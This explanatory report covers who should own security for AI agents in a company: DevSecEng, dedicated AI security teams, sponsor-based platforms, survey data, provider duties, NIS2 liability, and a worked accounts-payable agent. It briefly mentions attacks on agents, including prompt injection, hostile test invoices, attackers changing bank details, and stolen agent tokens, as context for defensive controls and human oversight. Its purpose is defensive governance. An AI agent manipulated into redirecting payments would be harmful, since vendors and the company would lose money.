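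Developers often adopt AI tools before security teams hear of them. For this reason, the April 2026 CIO opinion piece *Cloud required DevSecOps. AI requires DevSecEng* proposes "DevSecEng", a closer union of engineering and security for AI. It also describes a split in which engineering handles authorisation inside applications, security handles authorisation for agents, and it is unclear who is responsible when an agent acting as a user does more than it should.

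Collaboration between engineers and security specialists would help most while the company is still building the agent. An engineer knows which fields a payment call contains, and a security specialist knows that an attacker will try to change the bank account. Together, they could write the gateway's account check before the first test. If the security specialist reviewed the agent only after it was finished, adding the same check might mean rebuilding part of it.

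The article is more cautious than its title. It answers "Maybe not" to the question of whether security and engineering should form a single team for AI, and says that DevSecEng "isn't a thing yet". The closest precedent it gives is the fusion centre, in which some companies have merged their security operations and fraud teams. Fusion centres show that such mergers are possible, but not that they make agents safer.

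A joint team may also find it hard to block its own work. If the payment gateway's builders and testers report to the same manager, they face the same deadline. Someone outside the team should therefore approve changes to the gateway and to agents' permissions. The proposal also focuses on the heads of technology and security, who could agree on a payment limit that the finance director would reject.

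### A dedicated AI security lead or team

Testing agents takes skills that most security departments haven't had time to develop. In the IANS survey, 16% of organisations used red teaming designed for AI, in which staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and 19% had defences against prompt injection. About 71% had never run adversarial tests on their AI systems. Adrian Sanabria, another IANS adviser, says that internal red teaming needs a lot of custom work and should eventually run automatically on every deployment, as code tests do. For the accounts-payable agent, someone has to write and maintain hundreds of varied hostile invoices. A general security team with many other systems to protect may never find the time.

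ISACA also wants one person to coordinate the work and make key decisions, while security, legal, risk, privacy and business teams keep their own roles. But it says companies should handle AI within their existing security practices. This favours a specialist lead inside the security department over a new department.

Cyera's *2025 State of AI Data Security Report* (2025) found that 7% of companies had a dedicated AI governance team. Governance is broader than security, so the share with a dedicated AI security team could be higher or lower.

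A separate AI team can make responsibility less clear. The identity team may assume that the AI team is watching agents' accounts, while the AI team has no power to change them. In a case like the theft of Drift's tokens, the AI team could claim the incident because the product was a chat agent, and the identity team could claim it because the attacker used stolen credentials. If the company hasn't decided in advance which team is responsible, they may spend hours working it out.

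### A central platform with a named owner for each agent

Under this arrangement, a central team runs the identity system, gateway and logs for all of the company's agents, and each agent has a named owner in the business. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a product for managing agents' identities, similarly requires every agent identity to have a sponsor. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* makes sponsors accountable for the agent's purpose, lifecycle and access reviews. Sponsors make these decisions without technical administrative access. Microsoft uses "owner" to mean a technical administrator who manages the agent's configuration and credentials.

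The June 2026 version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and issuing all such identities from one central system.

Under this arrangement, someone who understands the work and benefits from it decides what an agent is for. The central team can build each control once, instead of relying on every department to build its own, and can match the amount of review to the risk. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD, with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those at the top may need an architecture review and testing. When an agent comes with another company's software, MSD by default lets it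 operate only within that software. The case study gives no figures on whether this process has prevented incidents.

An agent's registered sponsor may not be paying attention to it. Simform, a technology consultancy, points out that the default sponsor of a new agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio is whoever built it. A developer who built the accounts-payable agent would be accountable for its business purpose unless someone changed the setting. When a sponsor leaves the company, the role passes automatically to their manager, according to *Control 2.26*, a guide to governing agents in Entra. That manager may never have heard of the agent.

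Microsoft warns that agents can multiply without being consistently sponsored or retired, and that inactive ones may keep their access. A company could require owners to renew each agent's access every six months, with access lapsing if they don't. An owner who forgot would then cause an interruption, which people notice, instead of leaving an unused agent with access to payments. On a shared platform, one mistake in the gateway can also affect every agent in the company.

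### The AI DevSecOps function under each arrangement

Under any of these arrangements, the AI DevSecOps function keeps the inventory, runs the release process, tests the gateway's rules, monitors agents and practises shutting them down. It also tells whoever accepts the remaining risk what could still go wrong. It shouldn't accept that risk itself, because it doesn't run the business process that would gain from the agent or suffer the loss.

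| Arrangement | Who performs the function | What it can do | What someone else must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security department | Security engineers | Set the tests, block a release and stop an agent | Judge whether the agent is worth the risk |
| Joint team | Engineers and security staff together | Build the controls into the agent and its pipeline | Approve the team's own changes |
| Dedicated AI security team | Specialists in attacks on AI | Design tests, set standards and investigate unusual behaviour | Manage accounts and cover nights |
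| Central platform with named owners | The platform team | Enforce the same identity, gateway and logging rules for every agent | Decide each agent's purpose and access |

No published study compares losses or incidents under these arrangements, so a company has to choose based on its own circumstances. It can also combine them. A named business owner seems worth having everywhere, because only someone in the business can say what an agent is for. The security department should usually keep the power to stop agents, since it is already on call. A specialist becomes worthwhile once there are enough agents to test, and a platform once departments would otherwise each build the same controls. A company with one accounts-payable agent needs neither, but someone still has to do the security work.

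### What the ownership surveys asked

Two surveys from 2025 seem to contradict each other about who is in charge of AI security, but people cite both slightly inaccurately. They cite one as finding that chief information officers (CIOs), who run IT departments, control AI security decisions in 29% of organisations and chief information security officers (CISOs) in 14.5%, and the other as finding that 84% of CISOs formally own AI security.

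The lower figures come from Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025). Acuvity, a company that sold AI security products, first published the report, as Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report* shows. Acuvity's chief executive signs the current edition as a Proofpoint executive. The 84% comes from *The 15% Advantage* (2025) by HackerOne, which sells security testing by outside researchers. Oxford Economics ran the survey with HackerOne and lists the result as a consulting report, which suggests that HackerOne paid for it. ISACA's 2026 poll provides a third comparison.

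| | Proofpoint | HackerOne | ISACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | Who has primary responsibility for AI security, choosing one answer | Whether the CISO is responsible for AI security | Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm |
| Respondents | More than 275 senior staff in security, IT, risk and compliance | 400 CISOs | More than 3,400 professionals in audit, security, privacy and related fields |
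| Countries | United States | United States, UK, Australia and Singapore | Worldwide |
| Result for CISOs | 14.5% | 84% | 13% |
| Result for CIOs | 29%, including the rest of the IT organisation | Not reported | 18%, including chief technology officers |
| Organisation behind it | A security vendor | A security vendor | A professional association that sells training |

The results are compatible because the questions differ. Suppose that in every company the CIO has primary responsibility for AI security and the CISO is responsible for carrying it out. On the single-choice question, 0% of respondents would name the CISO, but in a survey that asked CISOs whether they were responsible, 100% would say yes.

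Proofpoint's summary overstates its survey results. It says that CIOs control 29% of AI security decisions, but the survey asked about responsibility, not the number of decisions. The 29% of respondents chose "CIO/IT Org", which could include a security department that reports to the CIO. The report also emphasises that CISOs ranked fourth at 14.5%, behind infrastructure teams at 15%, but with 275 respondents that difference is about one person.

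A smaller reason for caution is that the same report labels another question, on expected incidents, "select one only", although the answers add up to about 300%. The answers on responsibility add up to 98%, so respondents probably did choose only one there, but the mislabelled question suggests careless editing.

The meaning of the 84% figure has changed as people repeated it. HackerOne's report describes CISOs as "now responsible for AI security" but doesn't include the question they answered. The company's press release changed "AI security" to "AI safety", which usually means something different. By November, the headline of Entrekin's *Most CISOs now own AI security* (2025) had changed "responsible for" to "own". None of the three mentions formal ownership, which would require something like a written policy or job description.

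Both vendors had a commercial interest in the answer. Acuvity could sell more if companies believed nobody had AI security under control, and HackerOne could sell more to CISOs who felt newly responsible for it. Steve Martano, who advises IANS's clients, told IT Brief New Zealand that most data on AI risk comes from vendors. IANS's survey avoids that problem but has only 113 respondents.

When ISACA asked respondents who is to blame for harm, the most common answer was the board or executives, at 28%. The figure is 38% in another ISACA release, perhaps because it covers a different group of respondents. In both releases, 20% of respondents didn't know.

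All three surveys asked about AI in general, so respondents might have been thinking of employees pasting documents into a chatbot rather than agents. A company would learn more by asking its heads of finance, engineering and security who can stop a particular agent, and checking whether they give the same name.

### Duties shared with a provider

Some of the controls belong to another company. OpenAI distinguishes between agents that a company runs on its own infrastructure and agents that run on a provider's platform:

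| Duty | Company runs the agent | Provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operate the model | Provider | Provider |
| Secure the harness and the machines it runs on | Company | Provider |
| Protect stored credentials | Company | Provider, for those its platform holds |
| Limit what those credentials permit | Company | Company |
| Secure connectors inside the company's network | Company | Company |
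| Decide who may use the agent, on which data and with what approval | Company | Company |

In both cases, OpenAI holds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI benefits from this position because it doesn't want to be responsible for its customers' payments. But IMDA, which does not sell agents, took the same position in the first version of its framework, in January 2026. The position is also practical for Harlow Paper, which has a contract with the company that owes it money but not with that company's model provider.

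A company responsible for its agents' security doesn't control everything that affects it. When Anthropic passed some requests to an older model, customers' agents may have become easier to attack even though the customers had changed nothing. Only Anthropic could have prevented that, while capping the payments agents could make was up to the customers.

IMDA advises companies to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts with providers, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. It also recommends checking whether the product has features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the product lacks them, the company can restrict the data the agent can access or build the system itself. For the accounts-payable agent, the contract should also require notice before the provider changes the model or its safeguards, a maximum time for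 revoking tokens, and a contact who answers at night.

### Management's liability under NIS2

The NIS2 directive (European Union, 2022) makes management ultimately responsible for cybersecurity. It covers "essential" and "important" entities, mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It works through national laws, so the details vary by country. Its articles on management, security measures and penalties don't mention AI, but they cover the network and information systems that an organisation uses for its operations, which would include an agent connected to them.

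Under Article 20, the management body must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation, and national law must allow that body to be held liable for infringements. Its members must also take training so they can assess the risks. The board doesn't have to approve every agent and can delegate the daily work, but it can't defend itself by saying that cybersecurity was entirely the CISO's responsibility.

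Article 21 lists the measures, which include access control, incident handling, backups and the security of suppliers. An organisation must consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, so hiring a provider to run the agent adds to the board's duties. The measures must be proportionate to the organisation's size, its exposure to risk and the likely harm. An agent that only drafts replies would therefore justify less work than one that makes payments.

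Article 32 requires countries to allow an essential entity's legal representatives to be held liable for failing to ensure compliance, and Article 33 extends this to important entities. For essential entities, authorities must also be able to seek to temporarily ban a chief executive from managing the organisation, but only after other measures have failed and the organisation has missed a deadline to fix the problems. The ban ends when the organisation complies. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, whichever is higher, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones.

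NIS2 may also require someone to decide at night whether to report an incident. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification. Suppose the directive covers the company whose monitoring software found £54,000 of false payments at 2:10 on a Wednesday morning. If staff learned of the payments immediately, the early warning would be due by 2:10 on Thursday morning, almost 14 hours before the money was due to leave.

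Deciding whether the incident is significant takes judgement. The definition includes incidents that are "capable of causing" severe operational disruption or financial loss, so the incident may still be significant even if the payments were cancelled in time. The company should name a lawyer or compliance officer to interpret the directive so that the night-duty employee doesn't have to do it alone.

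The European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 on 20 January 2026. In June, ISC2 (2026), an association of security professionals, still described them as proposals. According to the European Parliament's summary, one aim is to let organisations obtain certificates that make compliance easier.

### Duties for the accounts-payable agent

Suppose the company names the head of accounts payable as the agent's owner and gives the AI DevSecOps function to two engineers in the security department. The head of accounts payable can decide what the agent is for, but shouldn't accept losses larger than they could approve as spending. With a daily cap of £60,000, that decision belongs to the finance director, who might sign this:

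```
agent            ap-agent, release 14
risk             wrong payments could leave before anyone notices
financial limit  £60,000 for each day's payments
no fixed limit   harm from disclosure of vendors' bank details
accepted by      finance director
valid until      31 March 2027, or any new permission or higher cap
```

The payment cap doesn't limit the harm from disclosure, so the finance director should ask the manager of the vendor database about that harm before signing.

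The head of security can block a release, a new permission, a change to the gateway or a higher cap. If the finance director disagrees, the chief executive decides and records the reason. Anyone can stop the agent without permission, but restarting it takes two people. In a smaller company, one person might hold several of these roles, but nobody should approve a permission they requested. Each person named in the table needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

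| Duty | Who decides | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Define the agent's purpose | Head of accounts payable | AI DevSecOps engineers record it in the inventory |
| Release a new version | Head of accounts payable, after the tests | Software engineers build it and AI DevSecOps engineers test it |
| Grant a permission | Manager of the system concerned, such as the vendor database | Identity team |
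| Change a gateway rule | Head of accounts payable | One engineer writes it and another reviews it |
| Raise a payment cap | Finance director | Payment system administrator |
| Accept the remaining risk | Finance director, or the board if the possible loss exceeds the director's authority | AI DevSecOps engineers supply the evidence |
| Approve an escalated payment | A clerk who did not request it or change the bank details | Payment system |
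| Stop the agent | Security employee on duty or head of accounts payable | Whichever of them acts first |
| Restart the agent | Heads of accounts payable and security together | AI DevSecOps engineers |
| Notify authorities and vendors | Compliance officer | Compliance officer, using the security department's findings |
| Enforce the provider's contract | Head of accounts payable | Purchasing department, with advice from security |
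| Renew or retire the agent every six months | Head of accounts payable | Identity team removes access that nobody renews |
| Answer for harm | Finance director to the board, and the board to regulators | Head of accounts payable compensates vendors and corrects the accounts |
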